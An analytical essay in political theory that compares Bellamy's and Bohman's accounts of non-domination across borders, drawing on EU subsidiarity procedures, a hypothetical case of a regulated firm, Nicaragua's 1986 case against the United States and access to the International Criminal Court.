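Governments control a delegated body by writing its mandate, choosing its leaders and keeping the power to correct it. They lose control if the body extends its mandate and they cannot agree to reverse the extension. Bellamy's main example is the EU's Court of Justice. It interprets the EU treaties, which can change only if every member state agrees, so one government that likes a judgment can prevent the others from undoing it. Each judgment then becomes the starting point for the next, a process Bellamy compares to a ratchet.

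For the last step, parliament must be able to respond to what the international body has done. It can give the minister new instructions, ask for a change in the rules, or ultimately withdraw the country from the body. This step fails when parliament receives a decision as finished law that it must implement, and leaving the body would harm the country more than the law does.

Bellamy and his colleague Sandra Kröger propose letting national parliaments act earlier by putting forward European legislation themselves. A proposal would need the support of a third of the members in a quarter of the EU's national parliaments. They keep the threshold low so that opposition parties can use it, because governments have usually already agreed to existing policy. Bellamy also wants an assembly drawn from national parliaments to oversee a European monetary fund, which would make emergency loans. Taxes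 and spending would stay with each country, and a government that borrowed too much would have to restructure its debts instead of expecting a bailout. Greek and German voters would then have fewer decisions to share, which would reduce the conflict between them. The arrangement would not help much if a country in crisis needed a large transfer rather than a loan.

### A parliament objects to a European law

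In the Lisbon Treaty, EU governments agreed on a way for national parliaments to object together to EU legislation. The Commission sends each draft law to every national parliament. A parliament then has eight weeks to reply with a "reasoned opinion" if it thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. A parliament cannot use this procedure to object merely because it thinks the law is a bad one.

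Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. Germany therefore has no more votes than Malta. With 27 member states there are 54 votes, and the procedure has two thresholds:

- If objections reach a third of the votes, which is 18, they form a "yellow card". The Commission must review the draft, and may then keep, change or withdraw it, giving reasons. For police cooperation and criminal justice a quarter, or 14 votes, is enough.
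- If objections to an ordinary law reach a majority, which is 28, they form an "orange card". The Commission can still keep the draft, but it must justify doing so to the Council and the European Parliament. The draft falls if 55 per cent of the governments in the Council, or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament, agree that it breaches subsidiarity.

Bellamy's paper describes the orange card as an objection by 55 per cent of parliaments that forces withdrawal. This conflates two separate steps. National parliaments cannot stop a law without help from the Council, the European Parliament or the Commission, however many of them object.

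The first yellow card, in 2012, grew out of a dispute about strikes. A Finnish ferry company had planned to register one of its ships in Estonia and employ a cheaper crew, and the unions threatened industrial action. In 2007 the Court of Justice ruled that workers had a right to strike, but that a strike which hindered a company's freedom to set up business in another member state had to be justified and proportionate. Bellamy and others think such judgments upset bargains between labour and business that national democracies had worked out. Five years later the Commission drafted a law to reconcile the right to strike with the freedom to do business across borders. Twelve chambers objected, with 19 votes, one more than a yellow card required. The Commission denied that the draft breached subsidiarity, but withdrew it because it did not expect enough support from the governments and the European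 Parliament.

The draft needed the agreement of every government in the Council, so an objecting parliament could put pressure on a minister who had a veto. The yellow card probably worked because it warned the Commission of a veto later in the process. The parliaments stopped a new law, but they could not change the rule set by the 2007 judgment, which had caused the dispute.

National parliaments did less well in 2016, when fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected to a draft law on the pay of workers sent temporarily to another member state by their employers. All but one of the countries were in central or eastern Europe, and many of their firms competed by offering cheaper labour. The chambers' 22 votes were more than enough for a yellow card. The Commission kept the draft, which needed only a qualified majority in the Council, and it became law in 2018. Bellamy would let states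 opt out of more majority decisions, but he would also let the other states block an opt-out that harmed them or allowed free-riding. The other states would surely have blocked an opt-out from this law, because the countries that wanted one were sending the workers, so the objecting parliaments would have had a second hearing but still lost.

### Courts and elections

Pettit and Bellamy want the same kind of freedom but disagree about who should have the last word in protecting it. According to Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014), Pettit does not trust elections alone to protect minorities. He also wants people to be able to challenge decisions between elections, including in court. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), Bellamy argues that party competition and majority decisions protect rights better than courts do, because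 politicians who ignore people may lose their seats, while judges who strike down a law have no comparable reason to treat everyone's views equally. He thinks this makes judicial review a form of arbitrary rule that tends to benefit the privileged.

Hickey (2018), in *The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review*, traces the dispute to Pettit's idea that institutions must force a government towards policies that every citizen is disposed to find acceptable. If there is such a standard, a court can claim to apply it against the majority. Hickey thinks this is a good reason for judicial review. Bellamy thinks that citizens disagree about what everyone ought to find acceptable, and that a few judges should not settle the question for millions of voters.

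Even so, he leaves some room for courts. The title of his reply to Hickey, *The republican core of the case for judicial review* (2019), includes the claim that political constitutionalism requires "equality of power and weak review". Under weak review a court can find that a law violates rights, but elected politicians make the final decision. British courts, for example, can declare an act of parliament incompatible with human rights without striking it down.

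Bellamy would apply the same idea to the Court of Justice. He adopts the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's suggestion that a government which disputes a judgment could appeal to the other governments, who could overturn it by a large majority. Bellamy expects them to sympathize with a country in unusual circumstances but to resist frivolous appeals, since each relies on the others to keep their commitments. This is plausible for a trade dispute, where another member state would lose out if the appeal succeeded, but less so when a government has mistreated asylum seekers, who have no votes in any of the countries concerned. Several of the governments hearing the appeal may want to do the same thing. Pettit's case for courts is much stronger here. Ministers rather than a parliament would also have the final say, so Bellamy's argument for trusting elected legislatures supports the proposal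 only indirectly.

### A world of two great powers

The political scientist Glyn Morgan objected on different grounds in 2022. He doubts that a Europe of separate peoples can survive in a world led by the United States and China. He argues that the EU already lacks the power to protect its political and economic interests, and that Bellamy's reforms would weaken it further.

Every additional parliament that has to consent adds delay and gives an outside power another place to apply pressure. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement at the United Nations criticising China's human rights record. A Chinese state company had bought a majority stake in the port of Piraeus the year before. Greece's motives are open to dispute, but because the EU required unanimity, China needed the support of only one member to block the statement. Opt-outs could create a similar problem, since a great power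 can offer each member a reason to stay out of a common policy.

In his reply to Morgan and four other critics, Bellamy says, "by and large, I stick to my guns". He still considers a republican association of states the most plausible way to achieve a global order without domination, and calls it a realistic utopia.

Bellamy accepts that states must act together against threats that none of them can handle alone. His model allows them to give a joint body strong powers over trade or defence, provided that they set its mandate together and can change it. Parliaments could approve the aims and limits of a negotiation in advance, leave the negotiators free to move quickly within them, and examine the result afterwards. Bellamy could also refuse opt-outs from external policy, since he already allows states to block opt-outs that would harm the others. A common policy that national parliaments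 have debated and accepted may also last longer under foreign pressure than one that voters regard as Brussels's idea.

Centralisation would not remove the problem either. The EU is most united on trade, where the Commission negotiates for all the members, yet in July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most European exports. Its members disagreed about how hard to fight, and many depended on the United States for their defence. A European government with its own army might have done better, but a Commission with a few more powers over trade probably would not have.

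Morgan's objection is strongest in an unforeseen emergency. Advance mandates are useful when parliaments can predict roughly what their negotiators will face. If a great power makes an unexpected threat and demands an answer by the end of the week, the member states must either let someone act beyond the mandate or wait for their parliaments and risk being too late. Bellamy could allow temporary emergency powers that lapse unless the parliaments renew them. The parliaments would then keep some control, but only after the most important decision had been made.

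## Bohman: overlapping peoples and the power to start deliberation

Bellamy gives citizens influence abroad through a chain that runs from voters to their parliament, their government and the bodies that governments set up. James Bohman thinks this chain is already too long to give voters much control, and that many people affected by an international decision are not part of it. In *Democracy across Borders*, Bohman (2007) argues that democracy should mean rule by many peoples across national boundaries instead of rule by one people in its own territory. He uses the Greek word "demos" for a people that rules itself, and "demoi" for several. For Bellamy, the demoi are the peoples of states. Bohman adds cities, regions and communities that form across borders, and a person can belong to several at once.

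Bohman defines democracy as the institutions that empower people, as free and equal citizens, to form and change the terms of their common life, including democracy itself. His argument relies heavily on this last power. Citizens who can vote on a tax, but cannot reopen the question of who votes or which body sets the tax, lack an important part of self-rule. In *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), his summary of the book, Bohman explains that he wants democracy "across" borders and not "beyond" them. States would remain, but borders would no longer determine who can make claims of justice on an institution.

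### How agents come to control their principals

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. Voters are the principals of their government, which is in turn one of the principals of an agency such as the World Trade Organization. Principals are supposed to control their agents, but Bohman (2007) argues in *Democratizing the Transnational Polity* that agents often end up controlling their principals.

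People use agents because they lack the time or knowledge to do a job themselves, so they also struggle to judge whether the agent is doing it well. Bohman compares international agencies with bankers and with factors, merchants who sold goods on behalf of others. The clients of these bankers and factors were too scattered to protect themselves, so legislatures had to step in. Similarly, an agency with hundreds of economists can decide what counts as a problem, and which solutions are realistic, before any minister sees the issue. The minister then chooses from the agency's options, parliament relies largely on the minister's account, and citizens live under terms set by their government's agent.

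Bohman doubts that charities and campaign groups can fix this. An agency that helps choose which groups it consults gains some control over its critics. Poorer groups may end up answering to the richer ones that fund them. Taking part also requires money and legal standing, which the world's poorest people often lack.

Bellamy could accept most of this and reply that parliaments should supervise ministers more closely, as Denmark's does. That is a good reply for Danish voters, since close scrutiny can resist the reversal of control, but it does not help people who were never principals. Suppose three governments set up a commission to dam and manage a river that then flows through a fourth country. Closer scrutiny by the three parliaments would make the commission more obedient to them, but might lead it to give even less weight to the interests of farmers downstream.

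### Domination by a single people

Bohman also objects to the idea that democracy means one people making laws for itself within its own borders. The members of such a people decide who else can become a member, so foreigners who live among them must obey laws they cannot help change. These foreigners cannot challenge their exclusion either, because only members can put it on the agenda. Bohman therefore wants borders and membership to be open to deliberation like any other issue.

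A people can also dominate parts of itself. Bohman's example is the American city, which the law treats as a corporation with only the powers that larger units of government allow it. Its residents elect a mayor and council, but these may lack the authority to deal with the city's main problems. The surrounding suburbs pay for their schools largely from taxes on local property, and can ignore the effects on the city. The city then has to court developers in the hope that new offices and housing will raise its property values. Flint, Michigan, later provided a grim example of how little control a city may have, even in a state that holds free elections. In 2011 the governor appointed a manager to run the city, with power to overrule the elected council. In 2014, under another manager, the city began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it properly, and the corrosive water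 released lead from the pipes.

Giving cities more power would be only a partial remedy, because a city and its suburbs would still affect each other. They could form a single region, but the region would have neighbours too, and the same difficulty would arise at every larger scale. Bohman therefore stops looking for a people of the right size and asks how peoples of different sizes should deal with one another. He borrows the term "quasi-open agenda" from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Citizens who belong to several units should be able to use their membership of one to place items on the agenda of another. City residents could, for example, require a regional board to debate how it divides money between schools. The suburbs might still outvote them, but could no longer prevent the debate.

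A global people would have the same fault on a larger scale. The British political theorist David Held proposed subordinating national, regional and local authorities to a common framework of cosmopolitan law. Bohman asks who would decide what this law required. If judges decided, the framework would seem undemocratic. If a world legislature decided, it would have to explain why its will should override that of every other elected legislature.

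As an alternative, he looks back to eighteenth-century republicans such as Richard Price and Denis Diderot, who hoped federations would prevent a centre from dominating its colonies. Anticolonial republicans also feared for freedom at home, because a government that builds coercive power to hold an empire weakens the checks on itself.

### The democratic minimum

Bohman calls his threshold for non-domination the democratic minimum, the smallest set of powers that lets citizens start deliberation and change the terms they live under. He takes the idea from the political thinker Hannah Arendt, who described beginning as "the supreme human capacity". A citizen can begin something herself, whereas a slave can only respond to what her master has begun, even if she lives comfortably and the master asks for her opinion.

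Consultation therefore falls short of the minimum. Bohman illustrates this with John Rawls's "decent consultation hierarchy", an imaginary undemocratic society whose rulers consult its various groups before deciding. Bohman points out that the rulers may treat only certain reasons as relevant, such as those that fit one interpretation of a religious tradition. A woman who thinks this interpretation is unfair to women can speak, but her main argument will not count, and she cannot change the terms on which she is consulted.

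A constitution could make the capacity to begin deliberation a right by giving citizens the power to start deliberation about amending the basic rules, or the power to place an item on an open agenda for joint debate. The European Citizens' Initiative, which began in 2012, comes close to the second. A million EU citizens from at least seven member states can ask the Commission to propose a law on a subject of their choice. The Commission must reply with reasons, but it can refuse. The signatories have more power than people who answer an official survey, but they have no part in the final decision.

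Bohman uses the minimum to solve a problem he calls the democratic circle in *The Democratic Minimum* (2005). Democracy is supposed to make a society more just, but it can do this only if the society is already fairly just. People who are too poor or too despised to take part cannot use democratic procedures to end their exclusion. If they have at least the power to start deliberation, they can use it to demand the other powers they need. This does not guarantee a just result, since a democracy can reach the minimum for its own citizens and still dominate outsiders. People must also be able to use their right to start deliberation. Bohman says that extreme destitution has the same effect as tyranny, so his minimum includes some protection against poverty.

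### From communicative freedom to decisional status

Being able to talk about a decision is a long way from having a share in it, and Bohman describes how people might get from one to the other. In the case of the river commission, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Farmers and fishermen in all four countries can speak to one another freely. Each recognises that the others may raise a claim and expect an answer. Bohman calls this communicative freedom.
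2. They gain the power to put an item, such as the timing of releases from a dam, on the commission's agenda. The commission now has to deliberate about it. Their communicative freedom has become communicative power.
3. They acquire a recognised part in making the decision, perhaps through votes or seats on the commission. This is decisional status.

Bohman thinks that publics across borders will be "distributed", meaning that many separate groups will talk among themselves and to one another, as they do on the Internet, rather than join one worldwide conversation. Fishermen in one country may never read what farmers in another read, but some people will belong to both groups and carry arguments between them. Bohman considers such publics weak for now, because they influence general opinion but have no regular way to affect decisions.

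Bohman thinks that the political theorist John Dryzek, who puts his hopes in informal networks, overestimates their ability to challenge the powerful. Protest can sometimes stop a bad policy, as it helped stop an investment treaty in 1998, but protesters still have to wait for someone else to propose a better one. Bohman wants institutions that will take up what publics begin. He finds a rough model in the EU's Open Method of Coordination, through which governments agree on goals, try different policies, and compare the results in committees. Participants can revise the goals as well as the policies, and they need not adopt the same policy everywhere. However, officials carry out most of the process, and Bohman admits that it needs to become more democratic.

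### The same right at several levels

Bohman also draws his main principles of institutional design from the EU. Some institutions should be distinctly transnational, with their own tasks, while others should exercise the same competence at several levels. People should be able to make claims at each level. Bohman prefers a federal order in which the levels reinforce each other, so a person whose own state violates her rights can turn to a European institution, and can also claim those rights against the EU itself. By contrast, when an American state overrides a city, the higher level defeats the lower one.

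Bohman writes as though the European Court of Human Rights were part of the EU. It belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, and hears complaints against states. The EU's Court of Justice hears challenges to the EU's own institutions, but strict rules limit which individuals may sue there directly. The mistake barely weakens the principle, since two European organisations protecting many of the same rights is itself a case of repeated competence. A more serious difficulty is that the powerful can use the extra levels too. A company that pollutes the river can appeal in as many places as the farmers can, and it has better lawyers to do so.

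Like Bellamy, Bohman worries that EU judges and officials can extend the law beyond citizens' control. But he thinks the EU has a "deliberative deficit" because its citizens lack the power to initiate reform of the EU as a whole. He would give them that power directly instead of relying on national parliaments.

The widest community in Bohman's scheme is humanity. He treats membership in it as a political status that gives everyone, even a person whom every state has rejected, somewhere to make a claim. Arendt called this "the right to have rights", since people who lost their citizenship found that no one would uphold their supposedly universal human rights. Bohman regards the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes against humanity, as an early institution of this kind. He also notes that parts of the American Constitution protect "persons" and not only citizens.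 But membership is of little use where no institution will hear the claim or act on it.

Bohman expects change to come from democratic states that pool their sovereignty in regional projects, and from citizens who build publics across borders, as the opponents of the slave trade did. That campaign also shows how much such publics may depend on states. The abolitionists changed opinion in several countries, but the British Parliament had to outlaw the British trade in 1807, and the Royal Navy had to enforce the ban at sea.

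In her review of *Democracy Across Borders* (2009), Barbara Buckinx mainly objects that Bohman expects too much of informal publics, since strong states and organisations will go on dominating weak ones unless global political institutions can make the strong ones respect human rights. She also asks why he does not support a world state, which could contain several peoples, as Belgium and Switzerland do. Bohman can answer that even a multinational world state would have an authority at the top that people could not escape. But he concedes that non-domination needs some global institutions, and he does not explain how they would enforce a judgment against a strong state.

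### Could Pettit's standard be too weak?

In *Republicanism*, Pettit held that power is not arbitrary when something forces its holder to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. In a note in *Introducing democracy across borders*, Bohman criticises this standard as too weak because an authority could meet it while people remained dominated and unable to initiate claims.

A mine inspectorate that the law requires to protect miners' health, and that judges punish for neglect, may track the miners' interest in safety very closely. The miners can complain if it does its job badly, but they cannot change its duties. If they want shorter hours so that they can see their children, they may have nobody to propose this to.

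The disagreement stems from the definition of domination. Bohman follows the philosopher Henry Richardson, who thinks that dominating people means claiming a power to change their rights and duties. For Bohman, using this power is arbitrary if those people have no recourse against it and no effective chance to influence it. A benevolent colonial government still dominates its subjects on this definition, as it does on Pettit's, but Pettit could object that the definition leaves out cruder kinds of power. A gang that can burn down a shop whenever it likes plainly dominates the shopkeeper, even though it claims no right to impose duties on him.

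Pettit also has a good reply to the charge about tracking. His later work requires citizens to share control over their state, and an inspectorate could not meet that requirement, however good its record. He distinguishes between the people as authors, who choose their representatives, and as editors, who challenge what those representatives do. If citizens were only editors, responding mostly to what someone else had written, Bohman would be right. But citizens who can vote, stand for office and form new parties can also put new proposals on the agenda. A well-run representative state should therefore meet the democratic minimum at home.

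This reply works much less well across borders, where Pettit leaves people to rely on their own state, and Bohman's criticism is strongest there. A farmer below the dam is neither an author nor an editor of the commission's decisions, and he cannot start deliberation in the commission himself.

Bohman's standard was once closer to Pettit's. In *International regimes and democratic governance* (1999), he held that a reasonable expectation of influencing a process that responds to reasons was enough for minimal non-domination. He did not require control over the outcome, and he thought uncertainty about who would win was a strength of democracy because it prevented any group from dictating the result. He already held that everyone should be able to raise their needs, but his later theory makes the power to start deliberation central. The later theory demands more of how a decision starts but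 still specifies little about how it ends.

### Does starting deliberation give people control?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont agrees with Bohman that citizens should be able to shape the agenda and question the rules, but thinks he exaggerates what they can achieve by starting deliberation. Officials can listen to a debate and carry on as before. European public opinion has some influence because Europeans can also vote their governments out. Lafont argues that without votes or something equivalent, deliberation becomes the mere consultation that Bohman says is not enough.

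Voting, however, requires rules about who may vote on what, because a universal right to vote does not mean that everyone can vote everywhere. For the river commission, the voters could be the people on the riverbanks, all the citizens of the four countries, or everyone who buys electricity from the dams. Each choice would lead to different decisions. Lafont suspects that Bohman avoids this problem by focusing on a right that anyone can exercise from anywhere.

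Bohman replies with the example of an enlightened despot who lets his subjects vote for candidates, much as Soviet citizens voted for names on party lists. The subjects take part in a decision but do not rule themselves, because they cannot set the agenda. Bohman adds that decisional status was always part of his theory. In his view, people achieve it by using their communicative power and need not have it before they begin.

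The example shows that a vote is not enough, but Lafont had not claimed that it was. A second despot could let any subject bring any matter before a public assembly, listen to the whole debate, and then decide alone. His subjects could start deliberation on anything, but he would still dominate them. They would also need a share in decisions. Bohman's steps, which end in decisional status, point to the same conclusion. The power to start deliberation is therefore better understood as a way out of domination than as proof that people have escaped it.

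*Global democracy and the democratic minimum*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, makes the related criticism that people often judge international institutions by formal features, such as access for civil society groups, documents on a website or a parliamentary assembly. An agency could provide all of these without changing its decisions.

Bohman acknowledges that his account leaves open how deliberation can produce enforceable decisions. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single element, such as voting or protest, that makes a whole system democratic, and he expects different arrangements to work at different levels. This advice is sensible for an established democracy, where a parliament, courts and a free press support one another, but it is less helpful to the founders of a new transnational forum, who may discuss a great deal without being able to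 enforce what they decide.

### Is the transnational only the international renamed?

The international relations theorist Rob Walker has a different doubt. He thinks that anyone who moves beyond the state moves into the international system of states, so Bohman's transnational democracy is only another version of international politics. Bohman replies that the EU does more than facilitate communication between governments, because it has its own citizenship, deals with regions as well as national governments, and gives individuals ways to make claims against member states.

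Walker is right that these institutions depend on states. Governments wrote the treaties that created EU citizenship, and people hold it only if they are nationals of a member state. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, British people who had no other EU nationality lost it, including those who had voted to remain. But while they had it, they could live in another member state, vote there in local elections, and rely on European law in that country's courts without asking their own government. The distinction is useful as long as "transnational" refers to what people can do for themselves across borders, and does not suggest that their powers don't depend on states.

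### A hypothetical case: one firm and four states

In an imaginary case, a firm in country A runs a payment service that almost everyone in countries A, B, C and D needs. The firm affects the whole population of each country and can cut off any customer at will. C has an authoritarian government, and the other three countries are democracies. A, B and C have set up a treaty body to supervise the firm, but D does not belong to it.

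| State | People affected | Do they control their government? | Is it in the treaty body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | Yes | Yes |
| B | 50 million | Yes | Yes |
| C | 20 million | No | Yes |
| D | 5 million | Yes | No |

The treaty body formally represents 170 million of the 175 million people (97 per cent), but only 150 million (86 per cent) control the government that speaks for them there. The other 25 million are C's people, who do not control the rulers who speak in their name, and D's people, whose elected government has no seat. A transnational forum hears complaints from all 175 million, but it cannot bind A, which has the most direct legal power over the firm.

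Pettit would look first for states that can restrain the firm. State A can do so by law, and B can make rules for the firm's business in B's territory. He would want D to join the treaty body or form a coalition with B, since the firm would not want to lose 55 million customers. If C's government is oppressive, he would deny that it represents its people, though other states should still help to protect them. The forum could establish common reasons that A would be embarrassed to ignore, but it could do nothing more if A ignored them anyway.

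Bellamy would want an association of A, B and D, in which ministers answer to their parliaments and deal with one another as equals. The EU's voting rule would not make them equal, because it requires the support of countries with 65 per cent of the population, or about 101 million of the 155 million people in the three democracies. A could pass a rule with either B or D, but B and D, with only 55 million people between them, could never pass one without A. They would need a different rule, or at least a right to refuse terms they could not accept. Bellamy thinks that the democracies also have duties to C's people, but under his model those people have no way to insist on them.

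For Bohman, neither institution meets the democratic minimum. The treaty body can make decisions, but the people of C and D cannot start deliberation there, and the people of A and B can do so only if their ministers agree. The forum lets everyone start deliberation but gives them no part in the decision. He would want to connect the two, perhaps by requiring the treaty body to debate and vote on any proposal that enough people from the four countries support. Customers might also be able to bring the same complaint before either a court in A or the treaty body.

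Lafont's question about who votes would then return. In a single electorate of 175 million, A's people would have 57 per cent of the votes, so they could outvote everyone else whenever they voted together. If each country had one vote, D's 5 million people would have the same voting power as A's 100 million. Bohman's theory gives a good reason to avoid the first arrangement, but it does not specify what the four countries should use instead.

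The statist solution is better for D, because a seat controlled by D's parliament would give its people a share in decisions as well as a voice. It does much less for the 20 million people in C, who would have to wait for a different government or rely on the goodwill of foreign ones. Bohman's proposal would let them bring their case at once, if C's government did not stop them from communicating. But even if they won, they would have a remedy only if A had accepted a duty to comply and kept to it.

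## Courts facing a powerful state: Nicaragua and the International Criminal Court

A court can find that a powerful state has broken the law, but it usually needs other states to enforce its ruling. Pettit illustrates this weakness with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against the United States, whereas Bohman finds grounds for hope in the International Criminal Court. The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states, while the International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States has rejected the authority of both courts.

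### Nicaragua's case

In 1979 the left-wing Sandinistas overthrew Anastasio Somoza, whose family had ruled Nicaragua with American support for 43 years. The United States then armed and financed the contras, rebels who included former members of Somoza's National Guard. In early 1984 people paid by an American government agency also laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. On 9 April Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to rule that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in its affairs. Besides the contras and the mines, it complained of armed attacks, flights through its airspace and economic pressure.

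The court could hear the case only if both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States had done so in 1946 and had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. But three days before Nicaragua filed its claim, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the American acceptance immediately stopped covering disputes with Central American states. The judges ruled that the United States was still bound by the notice period. The United States had chosen this delay itself, as Andrea chose the delay in getting back the key to her alcohol cupboard, so the court did not dominate the United States by enforcing it.

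Nicaragua's own acceptance was more doubtful. It relied on a 1929 declaration to an earlier court, which the rules required it to deposit with the League of Nations but which it apparently never had. The judges decided by eleven to five that the declaration still counted. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists*, a book chapter that defends compulsory jurisdiction, concedes that the five dissenters arguably had the better legal arguments.

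In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the proceedings in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, according to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case. The judges could still rule for Nicaragua only if they were satisfied that its claims were sound in fact and law, and they heard five witnesses.

The International Court of Justice gave judgment on 27 June 1986, and its summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records the votes. By twelve votes to three, the judges rejected the United States' defence that it was helping to protect El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua. By the same majority, they found that the United States had violated the rule against intervention by supporting the contras, and the rule against the use of force by attacking ports and laying mines. Two of the three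 dissenters joined the majority in finding that the mines also violated a 1956 friendship treaty. The court ordered the United States to stop its unlawful acts and make reparation.

The judges rejected some of Nicaragua's claims. They found no clear evidence that the United States controlled the contras closely enough to be responsible for everything they did. They also declined to treat economic pressure, such as cutting off aid, as a breach of the general rule against intervention, although the 1985 trade embargo did violate the friendship treaty. Pettit's idea of alien control includes economic penalties and threats, so on his account the United States would have kept some lawful ways of dominating Nicaragua even if it had obeyed the judgment in full.

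### The veto and the missing compensation

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. The United States could veto any such request, and in July 1986 it had already vetoed a resolution about the judgment. Nicaragua tried again in October, this time expressly under Article 94. The Indian representative thought this was perhaps the first such request by any government (UN Security Council, *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting*, 1986).

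At the same meeting the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, said that "acceptance of the jurisdiction of the Court is a matter of consent". He pointed out that eleven of the other fourteen members had not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. This was embarrassing for governments that wanted to criticize the United States, but the United States had accepted that jurisdiction and had also joined a statute under which the court itself settles disputes about its jurisdiction. Four days earlier President Reagan had signed a law providing more aid to the contras.

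The draft resolution called for "full and immediate compliance". The United States vetoed it on 28 October, with eleven votes in favour and three abstentions, according to the United Nations table of meetings. A few days later the General Assembly also called for compliance, by 94 votes to 3, but it had no power to enforce its request.

The claim for compensation lasted longer. In March 1988 Nicaragua submitted its argument about the amount, and the United States did not take part. In 1990 Violeta Chamorro defeated the Sandinistas in an election and formed a government that badly needed American help. On 12 September 1991 the government told the court that it was dropping the case. According to *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017), its letter cited agreements with the United States on economic, commercial and technical development.

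The United States welcomed the decision, and the International Court of Justice removed the case from its list. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* mentions an original award of 12 billion dollars, but the court never awarded a sum. Its closing order, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991), shows that it was still waiting to hold hearings on the amount.

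If Nicaragua was free to refuse the deal, it traded a claim it could not enforce for useful aid. If the government could not manage without American money, it seems to have had no real choice. Either way, once the government dropped its case, the Nicaraguans injured by the mines and raids had no claim of their own to pursue.

Two other developments probably did more than the judgment to end the war. In August 1987, five Central American presidents agreed on a peace plan that asked outside governments to stop aiding irregular forces. In February 1988, the US House of Representatives refused further military aid to the contras. In the first case weaker states acted together, and in the second a powerful state's own legislature restrained it, as Bellamy would hope. The judgment gave opponents of the war another argument, but it is hard to know how many votes it changed.

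### Pettit's assumptions about international law

Pettit's order depends on international law, but lawyers have questioned his account of how it works. The Nicaragua case raises problems about the law on the use of force much like those that Thomas finds in economic law. Pettit mostly has treaties in mind, but the judgment rested mainly on custom, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, it had excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties. The judges therefore could not apply the UN Charter directly, but they held that custom contained similar rules.

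A state cannot withdraw from established custom as it can from a treaty. This helps weak states, because a strong neighbour cannot escape the ban on force by giving notice. But custom depends partly on what states do, and powerful states do more, in more places. A theory that concentrates on the control of agencies can therefore overlook custom as a source of both protection and domination.

*Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* contrasts two views of courts' authority over states. On the first, courts have only the authority that states clearly consent to give them. On the second, the equality of states is a constitutional principle, and states have a duty to go to arbitration or court when negotiation fails, because otherwise the stronger party can judge its own case. The chapter is not about Pettit, but its argument creates another problem for him, because republicans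 do not usually accept that powerful people may choose whether the law applies to them.

Compulsory jurisdiction also has risks. If judges can find consent in a declaration that a state never completed, they can extend their power, much as Bellamy fears the EU's Court of Justice does. A treaty that clearly obliged every member to accept the court's jurisdiction would be a better basis than a generous reading of an old declaration. But the United States and other strong states would have to agree to the treaty, and getting their agreement is the problem that a duty to accept jurisdiction was supposed to solve.

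The case also bears on who may complain of domination. Walters accused the Sandinistas of closing the last free newspaper, expelling a bishop and arresting members of a rival party. If only a representative state has a valid claim against outside control, as Pettit holds, the United States could have tried to defeat Nicaragua's case by arguing that its government was unrepresentative. The court did not require Nicaragua to show that its government was representative. This supports Gädeke's view that a people needs protection from outside domination whatever its government is like, since an invader can usually find fault with the government it wants to remove.

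### Who can start a case at the International Criminal Court

Bohman's example seems to avoid the problem of relying on one's own government, because its subject is what individuals do to other individuals. The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute, which about 125 states have joined. The United States, Russia and China have not. The court may act only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with a case properly, and an investigation can begin in three ways:

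- A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor.
- The Security Council can refer one, even if it concerns a state that has not joined.
- The prosecutor can act on their own initiative, with the permission of a panel of judges.

Victims can send the prosecutor information and tell the judges whether they think an investigation should be allowed. They can also take part, through their lawyers, in a trial that affects their interests, and seek reparations after a conviction. In 2024 the judges ordered reparations of more than 52 million euros for nearly 50,000 victims of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in a Ugandan rebel group. He had no money, so the victims depend on a trust fund that relies largely on donations.

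But victims cannot start an investigation, choose the charges or appeal against an acquittal. They also cannot ask the judges to review a prosecutor's refusal to investigate after a referral, though the state that made the referral can.

### Is humanity a demos there?

When a federal prosecutor in the United States brings a criminal case, the country is a party because a crime wrongs the public as well as the victim. Bohman thinks that in crimes against humanity the wronged public is humanity, and that the International Criminal Court lets humanity act as a demos. Rob Walker suspects that some favoured group will always speak for humanity. Bohman replies that even then, other people can use their membership in humanity to hold that group to its commitments.

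The court's investigation in Afghanistan is a good test of this reply. Because Afghanistan had joined, the court could try anyone for crimes committed there, including Americans. In 2017 the prosecutor asked to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, and the American army and Central Intelligence Agency, whose members allegedly tortured prisoners. The judges refused in April 2019, partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments concerned. Victims tried to appeal, but the appeal judges ruled that they had no right to. The prosecutor had that right, and her appeal succeeded in March 2020.

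Eighteen months later a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that because resources were limited he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State. People who had alleged to the court for years that Americans had tortured them could do nothing to change his mind. In Bohman's terms, they had been consulted but had neither decisional status nor a reliable power to start deliberation.

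States also limit access to the court. Syria never joined it, so Syrians needed the Security Council to refer the crimes of their civil war, but Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014. Governments also elect the court's judges and prosecutor and vote on changes to its statute. Humanity cannot change the court's terms, as a demos in Bohman's sense could, so the court is closer to a guardian that can act in humanity's name.

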